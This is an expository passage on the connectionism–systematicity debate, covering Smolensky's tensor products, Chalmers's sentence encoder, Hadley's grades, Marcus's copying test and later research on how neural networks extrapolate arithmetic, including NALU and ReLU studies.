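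Jerry Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied in 1990 with *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity*, reprinted as Fodor and McLaughlin (1991). Their first objection is that Smolensky's constituents are not actually present. In a classical system, every constituent is present whenever the whole is, just as nobody can write "Jack loves Jill" without writing "Jack". But the vector (1, 2) does not occur in the grid for 12, whose cells hold 5, 4, 5 and 3. Somebody can calculate it, but until then it is only imaginary, and something that isn't there can't cause anything. Classical constituents can explain what a system does because its processes act on them, and Smolensky's can't.

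They add that a vector can be taken apart in more than one way. The grid for 12 is the sum of the two grids in the table, but also of countless other pairs. Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, replies that one could also divide "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical system divides it at the spaces because it has machinery to do so, and a tensor product network has machinery to divide its grids by role.

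The objection about causes is harder, but it seems to fail too. Suppose a network has to reverse two-digit numbers. It can keep the second column of the grid and replace the first with three times the second minus the first. For 12, this gives 3 × 4 − 5 = 7 and 3 × 3 − 5 = 4, so the new grid is 7 4 / 4 3, which represents 21. The same fixed weights reverse every two-digit number, and the network never computes the vector for a single digit. The result still depends on which digit stood in which place, because the digits determined the numbers in the grid. Hadley (1996), in *Connectionism, Systematicity, and Nomic Necessity*, argues more generally that constituents can fix the mathematical properties of a whole representation, and those properties can then have causal effects.

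This would also explain why Smolensky denied that he was merely implementing a classical system. Guarini argues that a classical process works by manipulating constituents, so a network without classical constituents can't go through the same steps. Smolensky accepted that a few mental operations are serial manipulations of symbols. He hoped that networks could model conscious rule-following by retrieving and interpreting rules stated in language. Column addition, at least while a child is learning it, looks like one of those operations.

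### Possible and necessary

Fodor and McLaughlin thought their second objection was more basic. They granted that Smolensky could probably wire up a network that can represent *aRb* if and only if it can represent *bRa*. But the architecture would equally let him wire up one that can represent *aRb* if and only if it can represent *zSq*, or *The Last of the Mohicans*. They held that systematicity is a law of nature, so a theory of the mind has to explain why it must hold.

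Smolensky answered in 1994 that the classical theory doesn't explain systematicity either. The theory "gets systematicity by assuming it", he wrote, because systematicity is part of the definition of a symbol system. Hadley thinks this is slightly unfair, since classicists can at least point to the kinds of algorithm that would produce it, such as those in programs that process language. But he also argues that symbols make a system systematic only when suitable algorithms operate on them, so connectionists may assume the right connections if classicists may assume the right algorithms.

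Guarini adds that "connectionist architecture" is too vague a term for the objection to have much force. Being a network may neither guarantee nor rule out systematicity, but a tensor product network with vectors for *a*, *R*, *b* and each role can build *aRb* and *bRa* in the same way.

The two theories seem to explain systematicity about equally well. If the network uses one set of digit vectors in every place, gaps in its abilities would take extra work to create, as they would in a grammar with a single category of noun phrase. If the designer gives each place its own digit vectors, the sets might not match, as can happen in a grammar with separate lists of subjects and objects. Smolensky didn't explain how a brain would come to use the same vectors in every place. He chose the scheme himself, and he wrote that the learning methods of the time did not seem powerful enough for a network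 to discover how to represent language. The exchange continued for years, and Fodor (1997), in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)*, still rejected a later version in which the vectors encoded classical trees.

### Chalmers's sentence encoder

A sceptic could still ask how a network uses tensor products. Chalmers (1993) concedes in *Connectionism and compositionality* that a network that always has to extract the constituents before using them is essentially implementing a classical system. He therefore trained a network to operate on whole sentences without extracting their constituents.

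The sentences were active ones, such as "John loves Michael", and their passive versions, such as "Michael is loved by John". Each of the three slots (subject, verb and object) could hold any of five words, which gave 125 active sentences and 125 passive ones.

Chalmers used two networks. The first was a recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, a design by Jordan Pollack that learns to compress structures. Each word was represented by its own unit among 13, so three words took up the network's 39 input units. The network passed them through 13 hidden units and had to reproduce them on 39 output units, which forced it to compress the three words into 13 numbers. Passive sentences have more words, so the network first compressed groups such as "is loved" and then took the results as input, as if they were single words. Each sentence, active or passive, ended up as 13 numbers. Chalmers trained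 this network on all 250 sentences until it could decode every one.

The second network learned to turn the 13 numbers for an active sentence into the 13 numbers for the corresponding passive one. Chalmers picked 75 of the 125 pairs at random for training. He then gave the network the other 50 active sentences and used the RAAM to decode its outputs. All 50 were correct. Training in the opposite direction, from passive to active, also gave 100% accuracy.

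A table of memorised pairs would not have helped with those 50, so Chalmers concludes that the network was sensitive to structure. The network also never extracted a name or a verb in order to use it.

The test was mild, though. A sentence with three slots and five possible words for each is like a three-digit number written with only five digits, and making it passive is like swapping the first and last digits. Seventy-five random sentences would almost certainly include every name as both subject and object, so the 50 test sentences were new combinations of familiar words in familiar positions. The RAAM had also seen all of them, since Chalmers had trained it on the full set. When it was trained on only a random sample, it generalised poorly to the rest. *Distributed representations for extended syntactic transformation* attributes this to giving each word a separate unit. It reports 100%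 generalisation in Chalmers's set-up from 30% of the sentences once each word's code was spread over several units.

Chalmers wanted only to show that such a network could exist. He did not offer it as a model of learning, and he notes that people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences before they can form passives.

Chalmers replies to Fodor and McLaughlin's demand for necessity that a human brain wired slightly differently might not be systematic either, and nobody thinks this makes human systematicity an accident. He argues that we should ask whether the network would still have become systematic if it had developed in different conditions. In his view, a complete connectionist theory would identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain why normal development always produces it. He says connectionists had done the first but not the second, because nobody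 understood psychological development well enough.

Chalmers also thinks the 1988 argument proves too much. Fodor and Pylyshyn begin with networks that use one node per concept and extend their conclusion to networks that spread concepts over many units. They never say why the argument doesn't also apply to networks that implement a classical machine, which everyone agrees can represent structure. Some readers take the argument to be about all non-classical systems, which would exempt those networks, but Chalmers thinks that version assumes what it should prove. He thinks Fodor and Pylyshyn wrongly assumed that a concept always stays on the same units. In Smolensky's network the pattern for a concept changes with its role, and in Pollack's it changes with its position in the sentence. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* agrees that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but defends their conclusion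 against the examples from both Smolensky and Chalmers.

### Two ways for a whole to have parts

The philosopher Tim van Gelder introduced the terms for this dispute in 1990. A representation has concatenative compositionality if the representations of its parts are present in it, as "John" is in "John loves Mary". It has functional compositionality if there are reliable, general procedures for building the whole from its parts and for recovering the parts, whether or not they are present in the whole.

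The numeral 478, for example, contains the digit 7. In binary the same number is 111011110, which contains no 7, but anyone can recover the decimal digits by repeatedly dividing by ten and keeping the remainders. Binary therefore represents its own digits concatenatively and the decimal digits functionally, so whether a representation is concatenative or functional depends on which parts one considers.

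Van Gelder argued that functional compositionality is enough for the meaning of a whole to depend on the meanings of its parts. Fodor and McLaughlin, in their first objection, in effect deny that it is enough to explain how a mind works. The reversed grid and Chalmers's passives count against this objection, since both involve processes that respond to structure that is present only functionally.

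Other connectionists argued that structure can't be the main disagreement. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, point out that connectionists had been trying to build structured representations for years. Geoffrey Hinton, for instance, had represented facts such as "Clyde is grey" with separate groups of units for the relation and for the two things it relates.

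Chater and Oaksford accept that connectionism is a theory of implementation, but deny that this makes it irrelevant to psychology. They point out that neurons are so slow that a mental process lasting under a second probably has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence. One correct classical method for adding two numbers is to take 1 from the second and add it to the first, repeating until the second is 0. Most people can add 1,000,000 and 1,000,000 in less than a second, but this method would take a million steps, so we can infer from the speed of neurons that people don't add this way. Few would have thought they did, but the example shows that facts about implementation can rule out theories of thought, a possibility Fodor and Pylyshyn had played down.

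### Hadley's grades

By the early 1990s, connectionists could point to several networks that seemed systematic, and classicists could reply that none really was. Robert Hadley's grades of systematicity made the argument easier to settle, because they depend on what each network's training data included. He placed quasi-systematicity between the weak grade, which requires a network to handle only new combinations of words in familiar positions, and the strong grade, which requires it to handle words in new positions. A quasi-systematic network can also handle new sentences that contain other sentences, such as "Bill knows that John loves Mary", provided that the words of the inner sentence had the same positions in simple training sentences. In arithmetic, this would be something like working out (12 + 21) + 3 after learning simple sums.

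In 1994, Hadley reviewed six well-known connectionist models, including those of Smolensky and Chalmers, and concluded that none had clearly shown strong systematicity. In most cases, every word had probably appeared in every position during training. Smolensky's scheme differs slightly because it can bind any digit to any place without training, but a network still has to learn how to use the resulting grid. If each pair of a digit and a place has its own unit, and no training number ends in 9, the unit for a 9 in the ones place is never active, so the network learns nothing about it.

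The grades are also relevant to Fodor and McLaughlin's claim that systematicity is a law. According to Hadley, the linguist David Ingram told him that children pass through stages that correspond fairly closely to these grades. If so, very young children are not strongly systematic, and a theory of the mind has to explain how people become strongly systematic. A network that starts with gaps in its systematicity and later loses them would be more like a child than a network that never has gaps.

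Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *On being systematically connectionist*, tried to meet the strong grade of systematicity. They wrote that they knew of no major classicist who had conceded in print that connectionists had explained systematicity. Their network transformed logical formulas, and they tested it on formulas containing a symbol absent from the training formulas.

How much such a success proves depends on how the new symbol is encoded. If every symbol has its own unit, training never adjusts the connections leading out of the new symbol's unit, so the standard types of network cannot reach the strong grade. If symbols of the same kind have similar codes, the network can process the new one as it does the others. But then the designer has already built the new symbol's kind into its code, and identifying that kind is a large part of what the network was supposed to learn.

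## Marcus's copying test: trained on even numbers, tested on odd ones

In *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998), Gary Marcus trained neural networks to copy ten-digit binary numbers. Each network had ten hidden units, plus one input unit and one output unit for each digit. A network trained on all 1,024 numbers learned to copy every one. He then trained a network on only the even numbers, which end in 0 in binary, so the last input and the last output were 0 in every example. The only new thing in an odd number was the 1 in the last place. Given 1111111111 (1,023), this network answered 1111111110 (1,022).

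Marcus varied the learning rate, the order of the examples and the number of hidden units and layers, and the network still failed on odd numbers. Marcus (2018), in *Deep Learning*, recalls that networks trained on a few even numbers, such as 2, 4, 8 and 12, also copied the new even numbers 6 and 14, but output 14 when given 15.

Marcus's evidence that people copy odd numbers came from asking adults informally, though few will doubt that they do. He had more careful evidence from infants, on a different task. By his account, seven-month-olds listened for two minutes to three-word "sentences" with one pattern, such as "ga na ga", and then heard sentences made of entirely new words. They attended longer when the new sentences broke the pattern (wo fe fe) than when they kept it (wo fe wo).

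Marcus objects that psychologists were using such networks as models of people, who extend the examples differently. He doesn't call the network's answer a mistake, since it fits the examples as well as copying does.

### Why the last digit stays off

The failure follows from the rule for changing weights. Each weight changes by the error times the learning rate (a small constant) times the activity of the unit the connection comes from, so it stays the same when that activity is 0.

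Suppose a network for three-digit binary numbers has no hidden units. The weights from its three input units to its last output unit start at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3, and the learning rate is 0.05. For the input 110, which is 6, the last output is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It should be 0, so the error is −0.6. The first two weights each change by 0.05 × −0.6 × 1 = −0.03. The third changes by 0.05 × −0.6 × 0 = 0. After many rounds of training on 2, 4 and 6, the first two weights are close to 0 and the third is still 0.3. If the network now receives 111, its last output is about 0.3. That is closer to 0 than to 1, so the network answers 110.

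The network would have given the right answer if the third weight had happened to start near 1, but training on even numbers could not have moved it there. The last input unit's connections to the other output units are also untrained, so an odd number can cause errors even in digits that the network had learned to copy.

A hidden layer doesn't help. Hidden units are active during training, so the weights from them to the last output unit change, but that unit's target is always 0, so it only learns to stay off. Training on the other columns doesn't change this, because the equation for a weight into one output unit includes only that unit's target and activity. Marcus calls these two facts input independence and output independence, and together training independence. Output units influence one another indirectly through the hidden units they share. Marcus grants that this can produce useful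 patterns in the hidden layer, but the weights from those patterns to each output unit still have to be trained separately.

### The training space

Marcus defines a training space to specify exactly which cases the network can't generalize to. A number is inside this space if each of its digits had the same value in the same place in at least one training example. If the examples are 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, then 0110 is new but inside the space, while 0111 is outside it because no example ends in 1. The boundary depends on the encoding as well as the examples, since a different code represents the same numbers with different units.

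Marcus trained a simple recurrent network on sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a tulip is a tulip". This kind of network reads a sentence one word at a time and keeps a trace of the earlier words. Each word had its own unit. Given "a blicket is a", the network did not predict the new word "blicket". Marcus argues that more examples of the same kind would not help, because the network could train on 999 words in this way and still fail on the thousandth.

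The trouble comes from functions that give a new output for every new input, which Marcus calls universally quantified one-to-one mappings. A function is universally quantified if it holds for everything in some class, such as all whole numbers, and one-to-one if no two inputs share an output. Copying and doubling are examples. Saying whether a number is odd is not one-to-one because there are only two answers, and a network can get a new number right by putting it in a familiar category. Addition of two numbers is not strictly one-to-one, since 478 + 356 and 477 + 357 have the same sum, but it becomes so when one of the numbers is fixed.

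Marcus also tested whether the network failed only because, unlike people, it had no experience with a 1 in the last place. He first trained a network to copy both even and odd numbers, so that its last units had often been on. He then trained it to reverse strings of digits using only even numbers, and it did not reverse the odd ones. In another experiment, an extra input unit told the network whether to copy a four-digit number or to swap its 0s and 1s. It learned to swap on all 16 numbers but to copy only the even ones, and it couldn't copy 1111. In both experiments, experience with a digit in one task did not carry over to the other. People who see that WXH becomes HXW and HKX becomes XKH have no trouble turning SOC into COS.

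Marcus's result applies to networks that represent a number across several units and adjust each weight separately, however many layers they have. It does not apply to a network with one input unit for the whole quantity, because training on even numbers alone can set its single weight to 1.

### Elman's reply

Jeff Elman designed the recurrent network used in the "rose" experiment. His reply from the same year, *Generalization, simple recurrent networks, and the emergence of structure*, distinguishes two meanings of "outside the training space". It could mean a familiar word in a new role, as Hadley's strong systematicity requires, or an input along a dimension the network had never used. Elman says Marcus means the second, and that failure there is nothing to worry about. Cats that grow up without seeing horizontal stripes don't develop neurons that respond to them, and people can't see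 infrared light, although pit vipers can.

Elman thought the first meaning more interesting, and showed that his network could succeed in that sense. He trained it on 1,000 sentences in which "boy" was never an object. At first it hardly predicted "boy" after "the girl talks to". After 10,000 training trials it did predict "boy" there, because "boy" had appeared in many of the same contexts as "girl", "Sue" and "Bob", and the network represented them similarly. With much more training it stopped predicting "boy" there, as if the gap were now too persistent to be an accident.

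Marcus answered that the function in Elman's task isn't one-to-one. Several words can follow "the girl talks to", so the network only has to recognise "boy" as a member of a category, whereas copying has one right answer for each input. In arithmetic, Elman's result is like learning that a 9 can appear in a position where it has never appeared, which falls far short of learning when a sum requires it there.

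The infrared comparison seems to fit the network but not people. A person reading 1111 sees the same sign four times, and the last is no harder to see than the first. The network receives the four digits as four unrelated inputs, so a 1 in the last position, absent from its training, is like infrared light to it. Marcus's reversal experiment also counts against Elman, since the network had plenty of training with its last unit and still failed.

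### Networks that copy odd numbers

The test is easy to pass if the designer changes the network. In *Extrapolation in NLP*, Mitchell, Minervini and colleagues (2018) used five-digit numbers and networks without hidden units. The plain network had a mean squared error of 0.99 on the odd numbers. Each of four alterations to it brought the error below 0.0001.

- They reversed the code, so that an activity of 1 stood for the digit 0 and an activity of 0 for the digit 1. The last input unit was now always on in training, so its weights could change. The units also had no bias, a constant that units often add to their totals, so the network could produce the right last digit only by relying on the last input. Mitchell and colleagues call this "at best a cheap hack", because it fails if more than one digit stays fixed in training.
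- They required the weights leaving each input unit to form a vector of length 1 at right angles to the vectors of all the others. Training made each of the first four vectors point to its own output unit, which left only the last output unit for the fifth. (They also dropped minus signs from the outputs.) If two digits never changed, the last two vectors could point in many directions, so this method has the same weakness.
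- They used convolution, in which the network applies one small set of weights at every position. What it learned in the first four columns therefore applied in the fifth. This works for numbers of any length, and such a network can also learn to double a number, since doubling in binary moves every digit one place to the left.
- They converted the digits into a single quantity before training. They regard this as probably the only practical solution, but admit that it "cheats" by avoiding the difficulty. How far such a network can follow a quantity beyond its training range depends on its units.

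Mitchell and Bowers (2021), in *Generalisation in Neural Networks Does not Require Feature Overlap*, isolated the effect of sharing weights. They trained two networks, each from 100 random starts, on the 16 even numbers below 32 and tested them on the 16 odd ones. The networks differed only in whether every column had to use the same weights. The network with this requirement got 100% of the odd numbers right, while the one without it got 12%, presumably through lucky starting weights.

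They also gave networks a version of the infants' task, with a separate unit for each word at each point in the sequence. The networks had to tell sequences like "wo fe wo" from sequences like "wo fe fe", using words that had not occurred in training. A standard network scored 45%, about the same as guessing, and one that shared its weights across words scored 100%. There were only four test sequences, but the shared weights explain the success, because they can respond only to whether the first and third words match, not to which words they are.

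Marcus and many of his opponents had assumed that a network can generalise to a new item only if the item shares some active units with the training items. Mitchell and Bowers show that this overlap is unnecessary if a symmetry connects the new item to the old ones. A symmetry here is a change that leaves the task the same, such as moving a digit to the next column.

They also point out how much people in the original test rely on seeing that the same two digits occur in every column and that the input and output columns line up. A standard network has neither piece of information. Suppose each column had its own pair of arbitrary signs and the output listed the columns in a different order, so that !h*7@ might become 8j?:y. People would find it much harder to guess what to do with a sign they hadn't seen, although for a standard network the problem would be much the same as before.

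### Whether the designer built the variable in

Readers of Marcus's drafts had already made similar proposals. One was to move a single copying unit along the string, one digit at a time. He replied that this carries out the symbolic procedure "copy a digit, and repeat until the string is empty", with a network as one small part. He argued similarly that when one unit represents the whole quantity, the unit is a variable, its activity is the variable's value, and a weight of 1 is an instruction to copy. He concluded that neither design was an alternative to manipulating symbols.

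Marcus grants that convolution solves one class of problem, in which an object stays the same when it moves, but says the solution isn't general. In *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), he writes that people can "hack together" any number of solutions to the copying test, which he used only as a simple illustration, but that the wider problem of going beyond the training examples remains.

Marcus himself says that sharing weights across columns implements an operation over a variable. He explains that a computer copies a number by doing the same thing to each of its bits in parallel, and that shared weights make a network do the same. Mitchell and Bowers nearly agree. Writing about the infants' task, they describe algebraic rules and shared weights as two ways of meeting one requirement, though the rule is stated once for all words, while the network has a copy of it for each word.

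The two sides seem to agree about what these networks do but disagree about what explains their success. The designer decided that all columns are alike, and training only had to discover what to do in a column. This is the 1988 dilemma again, on a small scale, and Marcus seems right that something about the columns had to be built in. It is less clear that this had to be a symbol system. Convolution comes from a 1980 model of vision by Kunihiko Fukushima, eighteen years before the copying test, and was meant to recognise a shape wherever it appears in an image. It also leaves the network free to learn functions other than copying.

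Other tasks need other built-in help. Weyde and Kopparti (2018), in *Modelling Identity Rules with Neural Networks*, trained four standard kinds of network to pick out sequences with the pattern ABA. All twelve letters occurred in training, and only the combinations in the test were new. The networks still scored 50%, which is chance, so unused units can't fully explain the failure. To recognise the pattern, a network has to compare the first letter with the third, but a standard design has no built-in link between the unit for "d" in one position and the unit for "d" in another. When Weyde and Kopparti added units that make these comparisons, the networks performed perfectly.

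### Many rules fit the same numbers

Suppose the examples pair 2 with 2, 4 with 4, 6 with 6 and 8 with 8. The rule could be to copy every number, or to copy even numbers and subtract 1 from odd ones, which is in effect what the network in the copying test did. Marcus gives the second rule to show that no number of even examples can distinguish the two rules, so every learner must favour some rules over others. People favour rules that treat all the columns alike. A standard network in effect has a preference too, because it leaves unused weights at their starting values. Sharing weights replaces that preference with one closer to people's.

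The philosopher Saul Kripke used a similar rule in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). His operation, quus, gives the same answer as addition if both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, all her answers fit quus as well as plus, and they don't show that 68 + 57 should be 125 rather than 5. Kripke asked what makes it true that she meant plus. With a network, we can ask the easier question of which rule it will follow, and find out by giving it 68 and 57.

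Brugiapaglia, Liu and Tupper (2020), in *Generalizing Outside the Training Set*, proved that some learners can't extend a rule of this kind. In their task, a learner rates two-letter words. AA, GG and LL are good, AG and LM are bad, and the letters Y and Z never occur in training. Most people will say that YY is good and YZ is bad. Now exchange Y and Z wherever either is the second letter of a word. This turns YY into YZ but leaves the training words as they were. Write *L*(*D*, *w*) for the rating a learner gives to the word *w* after training on the data *D*, and *D*′ for the data after the exchange. If the learner has no built-in reason to treat the two letters differently, then

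*L*(*D*, YZ) = *L*(*D*′, YZ) = *L*(*D*, YY).

The first step holds because *D*′ and *D* are identical. The second holds because exchanging the letters in both the data and the test word doesn't change such a learner's rating. So the learner must give YY and YZ the same rating.

Brugiapaglia and colleagues show that ordinary networks trained by backpropagation are learners of this sort if each letter has its own unit (strictly, their ratings of the two words follow the same distribution over random starts). They then trained networks with one, two and three hidden layers on the 24 words from AA to XX and 48 mismatched words. The networks with a separate unit for each letter showed no sign of telling YY from YZ. When each letter instead activated three out of 26 units, so letters could share units, the networks rated YY and ZZ above YZ and ZY, though not reliably. The proof therefore doesn't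 rule out learning the rule, but it shows that the network needs some help, and the code for the letters is one possible source.

### The challenge in 2025 and 2026

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) makes the point about competing rules more general. According to the paper, for any limited range of training data, infinitely many processes agree as closely as one likes within the range and differ by any amount outside it. In one of its examples, a ninth-degree polynomial matches the sine wave to within 0.01 between −π and π, but at 2π the sine is 0 and the polynomial is about 12. Only the modeller's choice of representation and type of model can favour one process over the others.

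How well a network adds longer numbers also depends on the carrying rule. *A Group Theoretic Analysis of the Symmetries Underlying Base Addition* (2025) compares several consistent rules, including the ordinary one, in bases 3 to 5. Very small networks trained on three-digit numbers could add much longer ones, in tests of up to ten digits, when every carry was the same amount, as in ordinary addition, where it is always 1. They did worse with less regular rules, and the gap widened as the numbers got longer. The training length was the same for every rule, so the networks' inductive biases suited some rules better than others.

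Marcus believes that his 1998 argument also applies to large language models. In *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?* (2025), he responded to an Apple study of models that write out long reasoning before they answer. One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle where the player moves a stack of discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Anthropic's Claude solved fewer than 80% of the puzzles with seven discs and almost none with eight. Marcus saw this as the same failure outside the training data that he had found in 1998, though he conceded that many people also fail with eight discs.

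The puzzle only loosely resembles the copying test. An eighth disc raises the shortest solution from 127 moves to 255, which makes the task longer but doesn't put a familiar symbol in a position where it has never appeared. Readers who commented on the article also reported that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had solved the puzzle with eight discs and that another chatbot had solved it with nine. Training independence follows from the equation for changing weights, so it would not vary like this between models of similar design.

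In *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind*, Chuma, Otsuka and Sato (2026) go further than Marcus. They argue that his 1998 critique, restated in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind*, applies "without modification" to networks that learn their own representations, and that 25 years of larger networks haven't changed this. Their alternative is a memory that joins a role to whatever fills it by a fixed operation on strings of bits. In a simplified version, the role is 1010 and the filler is 0011. The memory moves the filler's bits one place to the left, with the first bit going to the end, which gives 0110. It then compares this with the role and writes 1 wherever the two differ, which gives 1100. Comparing 1100 with the role in the same way gives back 0110, and moving the bits one place to the right restores 0011. The operation works on any filler, including new ones. But the designers chose the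 operation, so the system never has to learn that a rule applies to every case, which was the hard part of Marcus's test. Chuma and colleagues report no experiments on cognition and no comparison with language models.

Their claim about existing networks is also too strong. Marcus's derivation applies to a token that never occurs in training, because no example adjusts the connections leading from it. It doesn't apply in the same way to a familiar digit in a new position, because a transformer uses the same weights at every position. Language models that read numbers digit by digit have seen all ten digits in training, so what is new to them is usually a digit's position.

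## Networks that receive a number as a quantity

When a network receives each number as a single quantity, a new number can differ from the training numbers in fewer ways, because every number uses the same input unit and no digit can appear in an unfamiliar position. Mitchell and colleagues used this kind of input to avoid the problem posed by Marcus's copying test, but added in a footnote that a network with hidden sigmoid units, whose output levels off, would not have copied numbers very far beyond its training range.

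### Straight lines beyond the data

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, is a widely used hidden unit that outputs its total if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. Its graph is a line with one bend. A network of ReLUs adds many of these bent lines together, so the graph of its output is made of straight pieces and stays straight past the last bend.

In principle, the last bend in a ReLU network's output could lie far outside the training data, but Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed that the output becomes nearly straight much sooner. They proved that, for extremely wide networks with one hidden layer that learn in tiny steps, the output approaches a straight line along any direction from the origin, and the deviation shrinks in inverse proportion to the distance. In their experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, a straight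 line fitted the predictions outside the training range almost perfectly.

Multiplying both numbers in the pair (3, 4) by 2 and by 10 gives (6, 8) and (30, 40). The sums are 7, 14 and 70, which grow in proportion to the factor and so lie on a straight line. The products are 12, 48 and 1,200, which grow with the square of the factor. A ReLU network can therefore learn to add numbers beyond the range of its training data but not to multiply them, although it can learn to multiply by a fixed number.

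Even addition needs suitable training data. Xu and colleagues proved that a very wide network, given enough examples, learns a linear function such as addition everywhere if the examples cover every direction from the origin. For pairs of numbers, that means including positive and negative numbers in all combinations. Errors were much larger when they restricted the training data to some directions. Pairs of numbers from 0 to 999 cover only a quarter of the directions, so the proof doesn't apply to them, though a network trained on them may still do well.

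A network's straight-line extrapolation can also have the wrong slope. In *Neural Arithmetic Logic Units*, Andrew Trask and colleagues trained small networks to copy numbers between −5 and 5 and tested them on numbers from −1,000 to 1,000. Always answering 0 would give an average error of 500. The average error was 494 for networks with tanh units (which level off at −1 and 1), 84 for ReLU networks, and less than 0.0001 for purely linear networks.

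### Fitting a square

Rocha and colleagues show what happens with a curve. They trained three networks, each with 64 hidden units, to square numbers between −3 and 3, and all three fitted that range almost exactly. Outside it, each failed in its own way:

- The ReLU network continues at the slope it had at the edge, which is about 6, so its prediction is roughly 6*x* − 9. At 6 that is 27, and the right answer is 36. At 100 it would be 591 instead of 10,000.
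- The network with sigmoid units levelled off, near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.
- The third network used GELU units, a smooth relative of ReLU that is common in transformers. It stayed closest to the curve between −6 and 6, but at 200 it gave about 1,100, and the right answer is 40,000.

More data doesn't fix this. A straight piece from (2, 4) to (3, 9) gives 6.5 at 2.5, but the square is 6.25. A network can reduce the error only by adding bends or placing them better. Rocha and colleagues trained a ReLU network with twelve hidden units, which allow at most twelve bends, on 5 examples and then on up to 150. Its error within the range fell from 0.399 to 0.052, mostly because the bends moved to better places, but the last piece was still straight.

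The same networks extrapolate perfectly when the target is made of straight pieces and the training data cover every bend. Rocha and colleagues give the example of the absolute value, which turns −5 into 5 and has a single bend at 0. A ReLU network trained on data that cover this bend gets the absolute value right for inputs of any size. But a network trained on three teeth of a fifty-tooth sawtooth would get the rest wrong.

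A network can extrapolate a curve if its units compute a suitable function. Xu and colleagues found that a two-layer network whose hidden units square their summed inputs could extrapolate a quadratic function. A four-layer network of the same units could not, because repeated squaring produces powers higher than two.

### The Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit

Trask and colleagues took this idea further and built the arithmetic operations into a unit, the Neural Arithmetic Logic Unit or NALU. It has two halves, one for adding and subtracting and one for multiplying and dividing, and a gate that chooses between them. If *x* is the list of input numbers, the unit computes:

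- *W* = tanh(*Ŵ*) × σ(*M̂*), the weights;
- *a* = *Wx*, the result of adding and subtracting;
- *m* = exp(*W* log(|*x*| + ε)), the result of multiplying and dividing;
- *g* = σ(*Gx*), the gate;
- *y* = *g* × *a* + (1 − *g*) × *m*, the output.

Training adjusts *Ŵ*, *M̂* and *G*. The tanh function squeezes any number to between −1 and 1, and the sigmoid function σ squeezes it to between 0 and 1.

The weights should be −1, 0 or 1, so that the unit subtracts a number, ignores it or adds it. Weights of 0.99 would make a sum of 10 only 0.1 too low, but a sum of 5,000,000 would be 50,000 too low. Training works by small adjustments, which would be impossible if the weights could take only these three values, so the first equation favours the values without requiring them. If *Ŵ* and *M̂* are both 5, the weight is 0.993, and larger values bring it closer to 1. A very negative *M̂* makes it almost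 0, whatever *Ŵ* is. Many settings therefore give a weight near −1, 0 or 1, while only particular combinations give a weight such as 0.6.

The multiplying half works like a slide rule, which multiplies numbers by adding lengths proportional to their logarithms. The logarithms of 3 and 4 are 1.099 and 1.386. With weights of 1 and 1, the unit adds them to get 2.485, and the exponential function turns the sum into 12. With weights of 1 and −1, it subtracts them, and the exponential function turns the difference into 0.75, which is 3 divided by 4. A weight of 0.5 gives a square root. The small number ε prevents the unit from taking the logarithm of 0. Because the unit discards minus signs, −3 times 4 also comes out as 12.

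In the main test, a network received 100 numbers. The target was the result of an operation on *a* and *b*, where each was the sum of a fixed group of the inputs. The network had to learn which inputs belonged to each group. The table gives each error as a percentage of an untrained network's error, so 0 is perfect and 100 is no better than random weights.

| Operation | Capped ReLU, training range | NALU, training range | Capped ReLU, larger numbers | ReLU, larger numbers | No hidden bends, larger numbers | NALU, larger numbers |
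|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* | 0.2 | 0.0 | 42.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *a* − *b* | 0.0 | 0.0 | 29.0 | 14.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| *a* × *b* | 3.2 | 0.0 | 10.1 | 5.0 | 29.5 | 0.0 |
| *a* / *b* | 4.2 | 5.3 | 37.2 | 17.5 | 52.3 | 0.7 |
| *a*² | 0.7 | 0.0 | 47.0 | 12.2 | 25.1 | 0.0 |
| √*a* | 0.5 | 0.0 | 10.3 | 12.1 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

The paper's main comparison is with the capped ReLU, which never outputs more than 6 and so is bound to fail on large sums. The ordinary ReLU, whose results are in the appendix, extrapolated on addition just as well as the NALU, as expected from the theory of Xu and colleagues. The NALU's advantage was in multiplication, division and powers.

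A network can also score 0.0 with a fair-sized error. In a second version of the task, the networks received the numbers one step at a time, over 10 steps in training and 1,000 in the test. The NALU's mean squared error on multiplication was 47, so it was typically off by about 7, but it scored 0.0 because the untrained network's mean squared error was 336,829. On division, the NALU did far worse than the untrained network.

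The unit could also help train other networks connected to it. Trask and colleagues attached it to a network that read number words, such as "five hundred and fifteen", and trained the two together on 169 numbers up to 1,000. The average error on new numbers was 0.41, compared with 29.4 without the unit. The combined network gave 79.6 for "eighty", a word that had appeared in training only in longer expressions such as "eighty one".

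### How often training finds the answer

We can't tell from the errors in the table how often a newly trained NALU arrives at the right weights. Madsen and Johansen (2019) set out to measure this in *Measuring Arithmetic Extrapolation Performance*. They trained on inputs between 1 and 2, tested on inputs between 2 and 6, and repeated each experiment from 100 random starts. They counted a run as a success only if its test error was below that of a solution whose weights were wrong by 0.00001. Madsen and Johansen (2020) applied the same test in *Neural Arithmetic Units* to two units of their own, the NAU for addition and subtraction and the NMU for multiplication.

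| Successful runs out of 100 | + | − | × | ÷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NALU | 14 | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| NALU's adding half alone | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| NALU's multiplying half alone | – | – | 31 | 0 |
| Network with no hidden bends | 100 | 7 | – | – |
| NAU | 100 | 100 | – | – |
| NMU | – | – | 98 | – |

The network with no hidden nonlinearity had an error of 0.0 on subtraction in the earlier table but passed the stricter test in only 7 of 100 runs. Madsen and Johansen say their results do not contradict the original ones, but show how much the outcome depends on the random initialization.

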